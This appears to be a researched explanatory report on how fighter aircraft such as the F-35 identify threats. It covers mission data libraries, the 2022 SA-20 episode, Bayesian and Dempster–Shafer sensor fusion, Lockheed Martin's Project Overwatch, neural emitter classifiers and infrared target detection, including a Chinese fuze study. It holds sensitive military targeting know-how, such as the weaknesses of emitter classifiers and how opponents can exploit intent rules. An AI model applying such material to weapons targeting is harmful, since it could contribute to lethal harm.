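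The US Air Force wants to make urgent changes much faster. In June 2024, one of its commanders said the service was "very close" to updating electronic warfare systems with new battlefield data within hours, according to AIAA's *US Air Force Close to Having Rapid Electronic Warfare Update Capability* (2024), which relayed a Defense News report. Trimble's *Rapid Electronic Warfare Update System Set For F-35 Test* described a planned system that would update an F-35 within hours of detecting a new radar signal, rather than the days or weeks the existing process took. Lockheed Martin said engineers retrained a model on a new emitter within minutes during Project Overwatch, a February 2026 demonstration covered in the next section. However, Trevithick noted that the total time to collect the data and return them to an aircraft was unknown.

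None of these figures shows how long a routine update takes now. A three-month file with 100 changes is a different job from adding one new radar signal, and a planned system may not perform as promised. Fenner declined to describe the current cycle, and DOT&E's fiscal year 2025 chapter on the aircraft, *F-35 Lightning II*, does not mention mission data.

A faster update is useful only if the new file works, and the laboratory has lacked the equipment to test its files realistically. In 2017 it was buying 16 signal generators, eight for each of two test lines. DOT&E expected these to make the simulated signals more accurate, but there would still be too few to imitate several modern missile systems, combat aircraft and their supporting radars transmitting at once. An entry that works on one clean signal may fail when pulses from many radars overlap. In fiscal year 2020, DOT&E reported that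 the equipment was still inadequate for full testing under realistic, stressing conditions.

Many allied air forces also depend on laboratories in the United States. Australia, Canada and Britain set up a joint laboratory at Eglin that develops and checks files for their F-35s. *53rd Wing delivers F-35 mission data file to Norway* (Risma) reported that a US unit's Partner Support Complex supplied Norway with a file ahead of its first F-35s, the first overseas delivery of Block 3F mission data to a foreign country. Aviation Today (2023) described a single US Air Force contract with BAE Systems to support the test equipment of the American laboratory and several partner laboratories. An ally that owns the aircraft and trains the pilots can therefore still rely on American facilities and contracts to keep its library current.

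### The SA-20 that the jet did not label

F-35 pilots ran into the limits of the library on NATO's eastern flank in early 2022. Twelve F-35As and about 300 personnel from Hill Air Force Base in Utah arrived in Germany on 16 February, eight days before Russia invaded Ukraine. *U.S. F-35s forward deploy to NATO's eastern flank*, from U.S. Air Forces in Europe, records that six of the jets moved on the day of the invasion to operate from Estonia, Lithuania and Romania. They stayed on NATO's side of the border and fired nothing. Their main task was to collect signals from air-defence systems and aircraft and build a map that NATO could use.

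In Defense News' *The US Air Force sent F-35s to defend NATO* (2023), Colonel Craig Andrle, who commanded the 388th Fighter Wing at Hill, described how an F-35 detected an SA-20 but did not identify it as one. SA-20 is NATO's name for two versions of Russia's S-300 surface-to-air missile system. Andrle knew what the jet had detected, and intelligence reports also placed an SA-20 there. He said the system was operating "potentially, in a war reserve mode that we haven't seen before". A war reserve mode is a way of transmitting that a military avoids in peacetime so that opponents cannot record it.

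The F-35 flagged the object for further attention. Personnel updated the data and loaded it back into the jet, after which NATO aircraft could identify and locate the system.

Andrle's "potentially" leaves open why the match failed. Defense News did not report how long the update took or exactly what the pilots saw on their displays. Trevithick explained that an F-35 still flags a signal that is not in its library, but that the pilot then has less specific information for deciding whether to avoid the area or continue. In Andrle's account, the software did not firmly identify the SA-20. A confident match to something harmless would have been more dangerous, because the pilots would have had less reason to question it.

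Outside information also helped in this episode. The signal did not match the library, but the intelligence reports made an SA-20 a likely explanation.

### Combining evidence with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine an initial estimate of this kind with a new piece of evidence. For a sensor that raises an alarm when it judges a track to be hostile, the rule is:

P(H | A) = P(A | H)P(H) / [P(A | H)P(H) + P(A | not H)P(not H)]

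H means that the track is hostile, A means that the sensor raises an alarm, and the vertical bar means "given". P(H), the base rate, is the probability that the track is hostile before the alarm, and P(H | A) is the probability after it.

Suppose 5 of 100 unknown tracks are hostile, and a sensor flags 95% of the hostile tracks and 5% of the others as hostile. On average, it will flag 4.75 tracks correctly (95% of 5) and 4.75 wrongly (5% of 95). A flagged track therefore has a 50% chance of being hostile, even though the sensor classifies 95% of each group correctly.

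If a second sensor with the same error rates also raises an alarm, and its errors are independent of the first sensor's, the probability rises from 50% to 95%. The next table repeats the calculation for other base rates.

| Share of unknown tracks that are hostile | After one alarm | After two independent alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | 78% |
| 5% | 50% | 95% |
| 20% | 83% | 99% |
| 50% | 95% | 99.7% |

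The same alarm can therefore mean very different things over a peacetime border and in the middle of an air battle. The software needs a base rate from a source such as intelligence reports or earlier observations, and a figure that was right at the start of a war may be wrong a week later. If the software assumes that half the unknown tracks are hostile when only 1% are, it will report 95% confidence after an alarm when the correct figure is 16%.

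Taghavi and colleagues apply the rule to each measurement in turn, using each result as the starting probability for the next. The method assumes that the measurements are independent once the target's true type is known. Repeated matches against one library can easily break this assumption, because a friendly radar that resembles a hostile entry will resemble it at every check. Treating three such matches as independent is another form of the double counting described in the previous section, and would raise the probability in the example from 5% to 99.7%.

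Two sensors can be partly independent. In *Decision Level Fusion*, Roheda, Luo and colleagues (2018) estimate how strongly two measured features are related and blend a calculation that assumes complete independence with one that assumes the closest possible relationship. The same kind of blend shows that the 95% result depends heavily on independence. If the two sensors always made the same errors, the second alarm would add nothing and the probability would stay at 50%. Two alarms give 87% with a blend of 10% full dependence and 90% independence, and only 65% with an equal blend.

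Roheda and colleagues tested their method on recordings from ground sensors that listened for people and vehicles. The method classified 92% of cases correctly, compared with 85% for the better sensor alone and 82% for a single classifier fed the measurements from both sensors. Those sensors are very different from a fighter's, but the result shows that extra data can reduce accuracy if the software combines them badly.

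### Leaving some belief unassigned

Suppose one sensor in the example classifies a track as hostile and the other, equally reliable, does not. The two results cancel out and Bayes' rule returns the probability to 5%, the same as if neither sensor had examined the track. The pilot might want to know whether the 5% reflects conflicting results or no results.

Dempster–Shafer reasoning distinguishes the two cases. It lets a source assign belief to a group of possibilities without dividing it among them, and belief assigned to the whole list means "don't know". If a sensor assigns 0.6 to "hostile" and the remaining 0.4 to the whole list, the belief in "hostile" is 0.6. Its plausibility, the highest value the evidence allows, is 1.0 because no evidence yet counts against it.

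Dempster's rule combines two sources as follows:

m(A) = [sum of m₁(B)m₂(C) for every B and C whose overlap is A] / (1 − K)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the beliefs that the two sources assign, and A, B and C are possibilities or groups of possibilities. K is the conflict between the sources, calculated by adding up the products m₁(B)m₂(C) for every B and C that have nothing in common. Dividing by 1 − K removes the conflict and makes the remaining beliefs add up to 1 again.

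The table starts with the sensor that assigns 0.6 to "hostile" and adds a second report.

| Second report | Hostile | Not hostile | Unassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 hostile, 0.4 unassigned | 0.84 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 not hostile, 0.4 unassigned | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.25 |

Agreement strengthens the belief, and disagreement leaves two equal beliefs that a display could show as a conflict. The method also does not need a base rate, which helps when nobody has a good one. If somebody does have one, leaving it out wastes information. Roheda and colleagues add that the method requires much more computation. Eight aircraft types, for example, can form 256 groups, counting the empty one.

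Dempster's rule is known to handle strong conflict between sensors poorly. Suppose one sensor assigns 0.99 to "fighter" and 0.01 to "bomber", and another assigns 0.99 to "airliner" and 0.01 to "bomber". The rule then assigns all the belief to "bomber", because it is the only possibility both sensors support, even though each gave it only 0.01. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj, 2026) traces this criticism to a 1986 article by the mathematician Lotfi Zadeh.

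This result arises largely because each sensor gave a score of zero to the other's top choice, ruling it out completely. Bayes' rule would give the same result from the same scores. If each sensor instead leaves 0.05 unassigned and lowers its top score to 0.94, Dempster's rule gives about 0.48 each to "fighter" and "airliner" and only 0.01 to "bomber". Another option, Yager's rule, moves all the conflicting belief to "don't know". With the original scores, it would leave 99.99% of the belief unassigned, which better reflects the disagreement between the sensors but gives the pilot nothing to act on.

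### A test on simulated aircraft

In July 2026, Bhutia and colleagues at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras reported a method that identifies an aircraft from its movement and the strength of its radar reflection. They were looking for a middle option between giving an aircraft the wrong label and giving it none. India's Aeronautical Development Agency funded the work.

The researchers had no public combat data, so they simulated 500 flights for each of eight types of object: fighters, bombers, airliners, air-to-air missiles, small drones, small civilian aircraft, and military and civilian helicopters. Each flight lasted 20 seconds, and the software made a new judgement every second. They trained three classifiers on 70% of the flights and tested them on another 20%. The best classifier identified 81% of the one-second samples correctly.

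To combine the classifiers, the researchers turned each one's scores into beliefs and left a share unassigned equal to its error rate, so the classifier with 81% accuracy left 19% unassigned. They also created two groups for aircraft types the classifiers confused: "bomber or airliner" and "military or civilian helicopter". If the scores within a group are close, most of the belief moves to the group as a whole. A belief of 0.40 in "bomber" and 0.30 in "airliner" becomes 0.60 in "bomber or airliner", with about 0.06 and 0.04 left on the individual types. Conflict between classifiers also adds belief to these groups.

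This method scored 88%, compared with 85% for Dempster's rule applied to the same three classifiers over time. The number of misidentified samples from bomber flights fell from 475 to 251. However, an answer counted as correct if it named a group containing the true type, so "bomber or airliner" was correct for a bomber. At least part of the improvement may therefore come from giving less specific answers. Such an answer is safer than calling a bomber an airliner, but it does not tell the pilot which of the two the aircraft is, which is what matters most.

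Some of the limits used to generate the simulated flights were also unrealistic. Airliners and bombers could fly at 75 to 105 metres per second, less than half the cruising speed of a jet airliner. Civilian helicopters could reach 200 metres per second, faster than any real helicopter. Bombers and airliners had identical speed and turn-rate limits, which helps explain why the classifiers confused them. The 88% figure shows that the method can work on its own simulated data, but it is not an estimate of accuracy in combat.

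In the second part of the study, software predicted whether each aircraft was hostile, non-hostile or suspicious. It checked whether the aircraft was getting closer, whether its nose pointed towards the observer and, for an attack from behind, whether it was flying in a similar direction to the observer. It combined these checks with a threat level for the aircraft's type. For example, it classed a fighter making an attacking manoeuvre as hostile and an airliner doing the same as suspicious.

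A simple decision tree got 93% of these predictions right. Combining its results over time with Dempster's rule reduced this to 85%, because old evidence still counted after an aircraft had changed its behaviour. The researchers' own method discards the old evidence when a new result differs from it by more than a set amount. It scored 93%, no better than the decision tree alone. They reported that its advantage was higher confidence in correct predictions. Higher confidence is useful only if it is well calibrated, and they did not report a calibration test.

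The 93% figure is also weak evidence that the software can judge real intent. The researchers labelled each sample as attacking or non-attacking using the same rules about movement that they gave the decision tree as inputs. The test therefore measured how well the software could reproduce their definition of an attack. Their study covered one aircraft at a time, and they acknowledged that it did not model deception or cooperation between aircraft.

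### From identity to threat

Two tracks with the same identity can pose very different dangers. A fighter 300 kilometres away and flying in the opposite direction may matter less than a short-range missile launcher just ahead. Lemons and colleagues say that the F-35 ranks its tracks by priority, but they do not publish a formula. The following example therefore uses invented figures and a simple measure of danger, the time until a weapon could reach the F-35.

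time = (range − weapon reach) / closing speed

| Object | Range | Closing speed | Weapon reach | Time until within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile fighter, approaching | 120 km | 600 m/s | 60 km | 100 s |
| Surface-to-air missile site | 170 km | 250 m/s | 150 km | 80 s |
| Unidentified aircraft, approaching | 40 km | 450 m/s | 30 km if a fighter, none if an airliner | 22 s, or never |
| Hostile fighter, flying away | 50 km | −200 m/s | 60 km | Already within reach, but facing away |

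The unidentified aircraft should probably rank first, although it is the only one that may be harmless. At that range, the software has 22 seconds to identify it, and pointing another sensor at it may be more useful than improving the track of a known enemy. A ranking based only on confidence that an object is hostile would put it last.

Each column depends on a different kind of evidence. Sensors measure range and closing speed, and the covariance describes the errors in those measurements. Weapon reach usually comes from a database, so its accuracy depends on identifying the threat correctly. If the software mistakes a long-range missile system for a short-range one, it may show the pilot a safe distance that is actually within the missile's reach. Reach also changes with height, speed and direction. For example, a missile has to fly farther to catch an aircraft that is moving away.

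Bhutia and colleagues used a much simpler scale, with three fixed threat levels based on each type's weapons and usual role. Bombers, fighters and air-to-air missiles were at the highest level and civilian aircraft at the lowest. The group "bomber or airliner" was at the middle level, which is too low for a bomber and too high for an airliner.

### Why intent is the weakest inference

Measurements alone are not enough to rank the fighter in the last row of the table. It is flying away but could turn round in about 20 seconds, and whether it does depends on what its pilot intends. Sensors don't measure intent, so software has to infer it from behaviour, which can have several explanations. For example, an aircraft flying straight towards an F-35 may be attacking, following an air route, or coming to take a closer look.

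An aircraft's approach may be only weak evidence that it is attacking. Suppose that 90% of attackers fly towards their target, but 30% of other aircraft also fly towards it at some point. If 5% of unknown aircraft are attackers, then by Bayes' rule, seeing one approach raises the probability that it is an attacker from 5% to only 14%. Detecting the steady beam of a missile-guidance radar would be stronger evidence, but a crew can also track an aircraft this way without meaning to fire.

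During the 2022 deployment, for example, the American crews passed Belarusian fighters on their patrols. "We just looked at each other," Colonel Brad Bashore, also of the 388th Fighter Wing, told Air Force Times, whose report Defense News published. The Belarusian aircraft were armed types from a country friendly to Russia, at the start of a major war next door. If one of them had pointed its nose at an F-35 and closed the distance, it would have counted as hostile under the rules of Bhutia and colleagues.

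An opponent can also exploit these rules. A pilot cannot easily change an aircraft's top speed or the pattern of its engine blades, but can fly like an airliner until the last moment or feint an attack to draw attention away from another aircraft. Intent can also change in an instant, unlike an aircraft's type. Developers can check a predicted type against the actual aircraft, but they rarely have a reliable record of what its pilot meant to do, so it is hard to train a system to predict intent or to test its predictions.

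## Where is machine learning used in detecting and identifying threats?

Library lookup works well when a signal arrives cleanly and someone has recorded it before. Developers are trying machine learning models on the cases it handles badly, such as radars with similar signals. They are also applying these models to two problems that don't involve the library: assigning reports that could belong to more than one track, and detecting infrared targets only a few pixels wide. Much of this work is still research on recorded or simulated data. A few systems have reached a flight demonstration, in which the software runs on an aircraft during a test, but a system is not fielded until ordinary squadrons fly with it.

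### Project Overwatch

On 23 February 2026, Lockheed Martin (2026) announced that it had flight-tested a machine-learning model for identifying emitters on the F-35. The test, called Project Overwatch, took place at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. The company had built and trained the model and integrated it into the aircraft's fusion software. In flight, the model "resolved ID ambiguities among emitters" and put its own identification on the pilot's display, which the company called a first for a tactical AI model. Trimble, in *Lockheed Martin Demonstrates AI-Trained Fix For F-35 Combat ID*, described the test as a company-led demonstration in which the model solved an identification problem in real time.

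Such an ambiguity could resemble the earlier example of the navigation radar and the missile-guidance radar, whose frequency, pulse length and pulse spacing overlap. A model that told the two radars apart before the radar's beam came round again would save the pilot a few seconds. This is only a guess, because Lockheed Martin did not say what the real ambiguities were.

A company spokesperson told Trevithick that the pilot saw information from both the existing system and the new one, and that the new system's information was displayed in the same way as the existing system's identification. The company called the model's identification "independent", which presumably means that the model reached it separately. The two identifications may still not be independent evidence, because both may start from the same receiver's measurements.

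After the flight, engineers used an automated tool to label new emitters. They took minutes to retrain the model to recognise the new class, then reloaded it for the next flight, all within one mission planning cycle. Jake Wertz, who runs F-35 combat systems at Lockheed Martin Aeronautics, considered this reprogramming as important as the identification itself. The Lockheed Martin announcement also mentions over-the-air software updates to Navy ships in the Red Sea, but Wertz described reprogramming the F-35's model on the ground. The company did not report how well the retrained model recognised the new emitters in flight.

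It also left out the figures needed to judge the model's performance: error rates, how many emitters or flights the test involved, how often the model applied a false label, and how often the existing system would have reached the right answer without help. It did not name the type of model.

That last comparison matters because a model can be more accurate than the library overall and still be unreliable when the two disagree. Suppose the library identifies 90 of 100 emitters correctly. The model corrects eight of the library's ten errors, repeats the other two, and makes five new ones. Its accuracy is 93%, but the pilot will see 13 disagreements, and the model will be right in only eight of them, or 62%. A pilot who had heard only that the model was better might follow it in all 13 cases and be wrong in five.

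Lockheed Martin also claimed that the model reduced the time pilots took to decide, but published no times. It said it would expand the model's training to improve reliability and accuracy, and would use the results to inform "potential integration pathways". This wording suggests a project still in development, and there has been no public sign since February that squadrons have received the model. The F-35's Block 4 upgrade, which Trevithick said has suffered delays and cost growth, is due to include a new electronic warfare suite, but Lockheed Martin has not tied Overwatch to it. The public evidence for Overwatch is a flight demonstration that only Lockheed Martin has assessed.

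### How a network classifies emitters from their pulses

Lockheed Martin has not said whether the Overwatch model is a neural network, but neural networks are often used to recognise patterns in sequences. The following is a simple design for one.

The receiver measures each pulse's arrival time, frequency, length, strength and direction. Software replaces the arrival time with the gap since the previous pulse, because these gaps are characteristic of the radar. A sequence of 100 pulses becomes a table with 100 rows of five numbers.

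The first layer of the network looks at three neighbouring rows at a time:

hₜ = max(0, W₁xₜ₋₁ + W₂xₜ + W₃xₜ₊₁ + b)

Here xₜ is the row for pulse t, and hₜ is the layer's output at that pulse. The training program sets the three Ws, which are tables of weights, and b, which is an offset. The "max" replaces any negative result with zero. The output is large wherever three pulses in a row fit a pattern that proved useful in training, such as a short gap after a long one. A second layer applies the same kind of calculation to the first layer's outputs, so it covers five pulses. A third covers seven.

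The network then averages the outputs over the whole stretch, which leaves one list of features however many pulses there were. A final layer converts the features into a score, s, for each type of emitter, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into percentages:

pₖ = exp(sₖ) / [sum of exp(sⱼ) over every type j]

Scores of 3, 1 and 0 become 84%, 11% and 4%. Each training example is labelled with the right answer, and the program calculates a penalty, −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigned to that answer. The penalty is 0.17 for a probability of 84% and 3.0 for 5%. The program adjusts the weights to reduce the average penalty over many thousands of examples.

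The network takes the order of the pulses into account, so it can separate radars that a simple library cannot. Suppose one radar repeats gaps of 400, 500 and 600 microseconds between pulses, and another repeats 400, 600 and 500. Their shortest, longest and average gaps are identical. A receiver that reports only the range of values, like the one in Taghavi and colleagues' study, would find no difference. The network can learn that the 400-microsecond gap comes before the 500 in one and before the 600 in the other. An engineer could also store the full sequence in a library, but would first have to notice that the order mattered.

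### Overlapping signals, new modes and weak signals

When two radars transmit at once, their pulses arrive mixed together. Suppose one sends a pulse every 500 microseconds and the other every 700, starting 150 microseconds later. The first 11 gaps at the receiver are 150, 350, 350, 150, 500, 50, 450, 250, 250, 450 and 50 microseconds. The first radar's true spacing of 500 appears only once, and the second's spacing of 700 never appears.

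Library lookup therefore needs an earlier step, deinterleaving, which sorts the pulses by source. The software can separate them by direction and frequency, then search for time intervals that recur between non-adjacent pulses. This works well unless two similar radars lie in nearly the same direction or a radar deliberately varies its pulse spacing. If the sorting goes wrong, the software looks up a pulse pattern that no radar sent.

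Designers can instead train a network on mixed pulses. They can skip the averaging step and have the network assign each pulse to a source, or they can give each emitter type its own yes-or-no score. Separate scores are needed because softmax scores must add up to 100% across all types, so they cannot show that two types are present. But fifty emitter types can form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, so engineers have to simulate most of the training examples, and the network may do worse on real mixtures than on simulated ones.

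Radars can also change mode. If the training data include a radar's search and tracking modes under the same label, the network can give the same answer for both, as a library does with two entries. It is harder to identify a radar in a mode nobody has recorded, which may have happened with the SA-20 in 2022. A network might recognise the radar if some other feature of its signal stayed the same, such as the way its frequency varies, but it might also choose the wrong radar with high confidence. The training method does not guarantee either outcome.

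Weak signals reduce accuracy partly because the receiver misses pulses. The chance of receiving ten pulses in a row is 35% if the receiver detects 90% of them, and 3% if it detects 70%. One missing pulse turns two 500-microsecond gaps into one 1,000-microsecond gap, which may look like a different radar or mode. Engineers can delete pulses at random from the training data so that the network learns to tolerate the loss.

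A classifier can have high overall accuracy and still perform badly on weak signals. If a network correctly identifies 98% of strong signals and 60% of weak ones, and nine-tenths of the test signals are strong, its overall accuracy is about 94%. The weak signals may matter most to a pilot, because they often come from distant radars that the aircraft can still avoid. Lockheed Martin published neither an overall accuracy figure for Overwatch nor a breakdown by signal strength.

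Softmax also handles unfamiliar signals poorly because it depends only on the differences between scores. Scores of −7, −9 and −10 produce the same 84%, 11% and 4% as scores of 3, 1 and 0. If low scores mean a poor resemblance, a signal that resembles nothing in the training data can receive the same confidence as a close match. A library lookup that measures the distance to each entry would at least show that every entry was far away. Designers can add such a distance check to a network, and they would have good reason to do so for a fighter.

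### Retraining in minutes

Training a large network from scratch can take days, so a company that retrains one within minutes is probably changing only a small part of it. It could keep the earlier layers fixed and add an output for the new emitter. If the network condenses each signal into 128 features, the new output needs only 129 numbers, one weight per feature plus an offset. Alternatively, the company could store the average features of each emitter type and assign a new signal to the type with the nearest average. Adding a type would then only require averaging the features of a few recordings. Lockheed Martin has not said whether it used either method.

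Both shortcuts work only if the features the network has already learned can describe the new radar. If what distinguishes that radar was irrelevant to the network's earlier training, the fixed layers may discard it. Engineers can retrain the whole network to fix this, but training on the new examples alone tends to worsen its performance on the old ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Mixing old examples with the new ones reduces this loss. Adding an entry to a library leaves the other entries unchanged, although a signal may match both the new entry and an old one.

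The recordings used for training also need labels. An automated tool can group similar recordings quickly, but attaching the name of a missile system to a group requires intelligence about what was transmitting. If the tool attaches the wrong name, the network will learn the error. Researchers are studying weak supervision, which usually means training on labels that are incomplete, imprecise or sometimes wrong. AIAA's *Sensor Systems and Information Fusion* (2022), the proceedings of an American aerospace conference, includes *Weak Supervised Learning of Environmental Emitters* by Moseley, Foster and colleagues.

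### Learning between flights and during a flight

In Overwatch, the learning took place on the ground. A model can react to a new signal in flight without learning from it, because its weights stay fixed while it calculates an answer. News reports about "cognitive electronic warfare", the usual name for systems that respond automatically to unfamiliar signals, often don't clearly distinguish reacting from learning.

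In the most modest version Trevithick describes, the aircraft records unknown signals and does some initial processing before specialists analyse them. A more advanced version sends the recordings home during the mission and receives an updated library just as quickly. The most ambitious version would analyse an unknown signal on board, work out the best response and update itself in combat, then pass what it had learned to other aircraft. Trevithick calls this a "holy grail", and Overwatch did not attempt it.

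Learning in flight is harder mainly because nobody is there to supply the correct answer. Suppose a system groups unfamiliar pulses and guesses, with a 70% chance of being right, that they come from a particular missile system. If it trains itself on that guess, it will recognise the signal with more confidence next time, but the guess will still have a 30% chance of being wrong. If it shares the result, other aircraft will repeat any mistake, and their agreement will look like confirmation. On the ground, an engineer can compare the guess with intelligence reports before the system trains on it.

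The F-16 has a more limited form of the technology. Its radar warning receiver detects radar signals and alerts the pilot to threats. Trevithick's article links the F-35 work to an AI-enabled add-on that plugs into this receiver. Raytheon announced in February 2025 that it had flight-tested the add-on, called the Cognitive Algorithm Deployment System. An air force can use this approach to add a trained model to an old aircraft without replacing its receiver, but the model cannot identify a signal that the old antennas fail to pick up. Running the model on board also does not mean training it there. The public evidence supports a grade of flight demonstration, though that evidence again comes from the manufacturer.

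### Learned data association

A trained model can also help decide which track a new report belongs to. The conventional association distance is reliable only if the software's error estimates are about right. A model can instead learn from examples to estimate the probability that the report and the track come from the same object. Its inputs might include that distance, the time since the last update, the sensors involved and any identity clues.

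The training examples need a record of which object produced each report. Real flights rarely provide a complete record, because nobody knows the origin of every report from uncooperative aircraft. A simulator provides one because it creates the objects. But a model trained on simulated errors may learn error patterns specific to the simulator as well as those of the sensor.

Even a good match score does not settle the assignment. The table uses invented probabilities for two tracks and two new reports.

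| | Report 1 | Report 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Track A | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Track B | 0.50 | 0.05 |

If the software takes the best single match first, it assigns Report 1 to Track A and leaves Track B with Report 2, which almost certainly belongs elsewhere. Multiplying the probabilities gives this combination a score of 0.03. The opposite assignment scores 0.55 × 0.50, or about 0.28, and is much more plausible. Once the trained model has supplied the probabilities, conventional software can compare assignments across all the tracks and reports. Multiplying the probabilities is a simplification, because it treats the two matches as unrelated apart from the rule that each report goes to one track.

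A learned score could help most where the usual formula's assumptions fail. For example, an infrared camera may make larger errors near the edge of a cloud, and a model could learn this from examples. But the model could also do worse than the formula in situations its training examples didn't cover. A model trained mostly on pairs of aircraft might perform poorly on eight in close formation, whereas the formula treats every report the same way, however many there are.

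At AIAA's conference in January 2022, Jason Wadley and Kent Engebretson presented *Applying Artificial Intelligence to the Data Association Problem*. In the same session, Frey and three colleagues presented a paper on adapting a desktop fusion simulation to investigate anomalies in flight tests. Such a simulation could in principle generate training examples, though nothing public connects the two projects. The F-35's engineers named association as one of the fusion engine's steps in 2018 but did not say that a trained model performed it. Since neither paper is evidence that a fighter in service uses machine learning for data association, this use should count as research.

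### Finding small infrared targets

The first difficulty with infrared images is finding the target. If one of the F-35's six fixed cameras spread its 95-degree view over 1,000 pixels, a figure made up for illustration, each pixel would cover about 33 metres at a range of 20 kilometres. That is roughly twice the length of an F-35, so an aircraft at that range would fill less than half a pixel and could appear only as a faint dot among clouds and warm ground.

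Unmodified image-recognition networks are poorly suited to detecting such dots. Many of them repeatedly shrink the image, which helps them recognise large objects. After three halvings, each remaining point summarises an area of 8 by 8 pixels. A target of 3 by 3 pixels fills only 14% of that area, so the background can easily obscure it. *Infrared Small Target Detection Enhanced by Multi-Dimensional Fusion Attention* describes this loss of features in deep networks and adds a module that strengthens the response to weak targets. The researchers reported that their method handled clutter and weak signals better on a public set of test images, and measured a processing time of 46.7 milliseconds per image on a lightweight processor they had developed.

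*面向可重构边缘端部署的 SCAD-SSD 红外目标检测算法与实现* (Su, Hu and colleagues, Dalian University of Technology, 2026) addresses the same problem with a network of 3.69 million parameters. The network samples the image more densely to keep faint targets, uses their surroundings to help detect them, and applies a separate filter to reject background objects. It found 96.49% of the targets on a benchmark of drones in infrared images. It processed 104 images a second on a graphics processor but only 10.7 on the Zynq-7020, a small chip suited to equipment with limited space or power.

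That 96.49% is recall, the share of real targets that the software found, so it missed about 35 in every 1,000. Recall does not measure false alarms, which accumulate quickly on a fighter. If a network raised one false alarm in every 1,000 images, one camera at 10.7 images a second would produce a false alarm about every 93 seconds, and six cameras would produce one about every 16 seconds. Requiring a target to appear in several images in a row would remove many of these but would slightly delay the warning.

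The review *Airborne electro-optical target recognition algorithms* (2025) surveyed methods that use visible and infrared images and concluded that their performance in complex battlefields still faced many challenges. The infrared papers described here are research. The small drones in a benchmark are also very different targets from a fast jet designed to give off less heat.

### What "90% accuracy" against the F-35 measured

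In August 2026, several news outlets reported on a Chinese AI system that could recognise American stealth fighters by their heat. TechRadar's *China says new AI missile system can track US F-35s* mentioned tracking and a figure of 90% in its headline, but the researchers had measured something much narrower, and the article acknowledged that nobody had verified the system against real aircraft.

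The work came from a Chinese academy that develops air-to-air missiles, a state laboratory and the Beijing Institute of Technology. According to Antipov (2026), in *Китайский ИИ научили узнавать F-22 и F-35 по тепловому следу*, the researchers published it in China's *Journal of Electronic Measurement and Instrumentation*. They collected 3,245 infrared images. DonanımHaber's *Çin, F-22 ve F-35’i ısı izinden tespit eden yapay zeka sistemi geliştirdi* adds that the images came from a scanning infrared sensor for missiles and showed three classes of target: an imitation F-22, an imitation F-35 and a loitering munition, a drone that circles before attacking.

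The network had to classify each image as one of the two imitation fighters or the munition. It was right 97.1% of the time overall, and about 90% or more of the time on each fighter. Random guessing among three equally common classes would be right 33% of the time. If the network had correctly classified exactly 90% of the images of each fighter and all the munition images, the munition would have had to make up 71% of the test images to produce the overall figure. Either the classes were very uneven or accuracy on the fighters was well above 90%, so the 90% figure is better read as a minimum.

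These results are not detection rates. Clubic's *F-22 et F-35* pointed out that the targets were already in the sensor's view, and that the test did not measure whether the system could find an aircraft at a distance, follow it or guide a missile to it. The test also doesn't show what the network would do with an aircraft outside the three types it had to choose from, such as a Chinese fighter.

The researchers intended the network for a proximity fuze, which sets off a missile's warhead when the target is close. By then the target is large in the image, so the task is far easier than finding a distant dot, and the network's speed and size matter more. The team cut the network to 16.1% of the adjustable numbers and 19.2% of the computation of heavier designs. They also stored each number in 8 bits, which allows only 256 values. On the actual hardware, accuracy fell slightly, to 96.4%. The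 device drew 2.2 watts and took about 1.5 milliseconds per image. A missile closing at 1,000 metres per second travels about a metre and a half in that time.

That hardware used the same Zynq-7020 chip as Su and colleagues' system and processed each image about 60 times faster. The comparison is rough because the networks and images differ, but searching a whole scene for faint targets generally takes more work than identifying one already in view.

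The classifier might also help a missile ignore flares, the hot decoys that aircraft release. A flare lights up and fades quickly, while an aircraft's engine and skin produce a more structured pattern. Antipov cautioned that a real aircraft's pattern changes with the viewing angle, engine setting, distance, weather and countermeasures. The published work includes no data from a real F-22 or F-35.

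The lack of such data is a problem for anyone training a combat classifier. Semafor's *Fighter jet uses AI to better identify targets for the first time* (2026) cited a 2025 report warning that military AI can be unreliable because countries hide what their aircraft can do. The Chinese team built imitations to address this. How well the results carry over depends on how closely the imitations match the real aircraft, and checking that requires measurements of both.

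### What other fighters use

An advanced sensor can work without AI, although comparisons between fighters often treat one as proof of it. The Rafale's SPECTRA system identifies and locates emitters, and the Eurofighter's PIRATE sensor tracks aircraft by their heat, but both were developed before today's neural networks. Later upgrades may have added trained models, but readers can't tell that from a sensor's name. TWZ has reported six test flights for new F-22 sensors, which may also use conventional software.

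Germany has the clearest plan in Europe. It intends to fit an electronic-combat version of the Eurofighter with Saab's Arexis equipment and AI software from the German company Helsing. Saab and Helsing also flew an AI agent in a Gripen E in 2025, but its main job was to manoeuvre the aircraft in combat beyond visual range rather than to identify what the sensors had found. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) likewise presents its intercept, a project with the US Air Force Test Pilot School, as a step in airborne autonomy.

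For China, the public evidence is mostly research. Besides the fuze study, the South China Morning Post's *China’s red-eye AI just killed human pilots’ last hope to win* (2025) reported work on predicting an opponent's manoeuvres from infrared images. The researchers stressed that the software would help aim weapons and would not strike by itself. They pointed to an existing Chinese infrared sensor with a resolution of 0.375 milliradians, or 3 metres at a distance of 8 kilometres. A fighter 15 metres long would therefore span five resolvable points, enough to show some of its shape. A suitable sensor exists, but that does not mean anyone has put the software on a fighter, and an opponent might blind the camera with a laser.

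| Aircraft | Publicly documented machine learning | Grade for threat identification |
|---|---|---|
| F-35 | Project Overwatch's emitter identification | Flight demonstration, manufacturer's account |
| F-16 | Add-on for the radar warning receiver | Flight demonstration, manufacturer's account |
| Eurofighter | AI software for a German electronic-combat version | Planned |
| Gripen E | AI agent for manoeuvring in combat | Flight demonstration of a different task |
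| F-22 and Rafale | Advanced sensors, which do not establish that a trained model is on board | Not established |
| Chinese fighters | Infrared studies, one of them for missile fuzes | Research |

The grades partly reflect how much each country and company chooses to publish, so the table is a poor guide to which fighter has the best software. Lockheed Martin had a commercial reason to announce Overwatch, but a Chinese or French developer with a better model might have reasons to keep it secret.

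## What may the software recommend, or do on its own?

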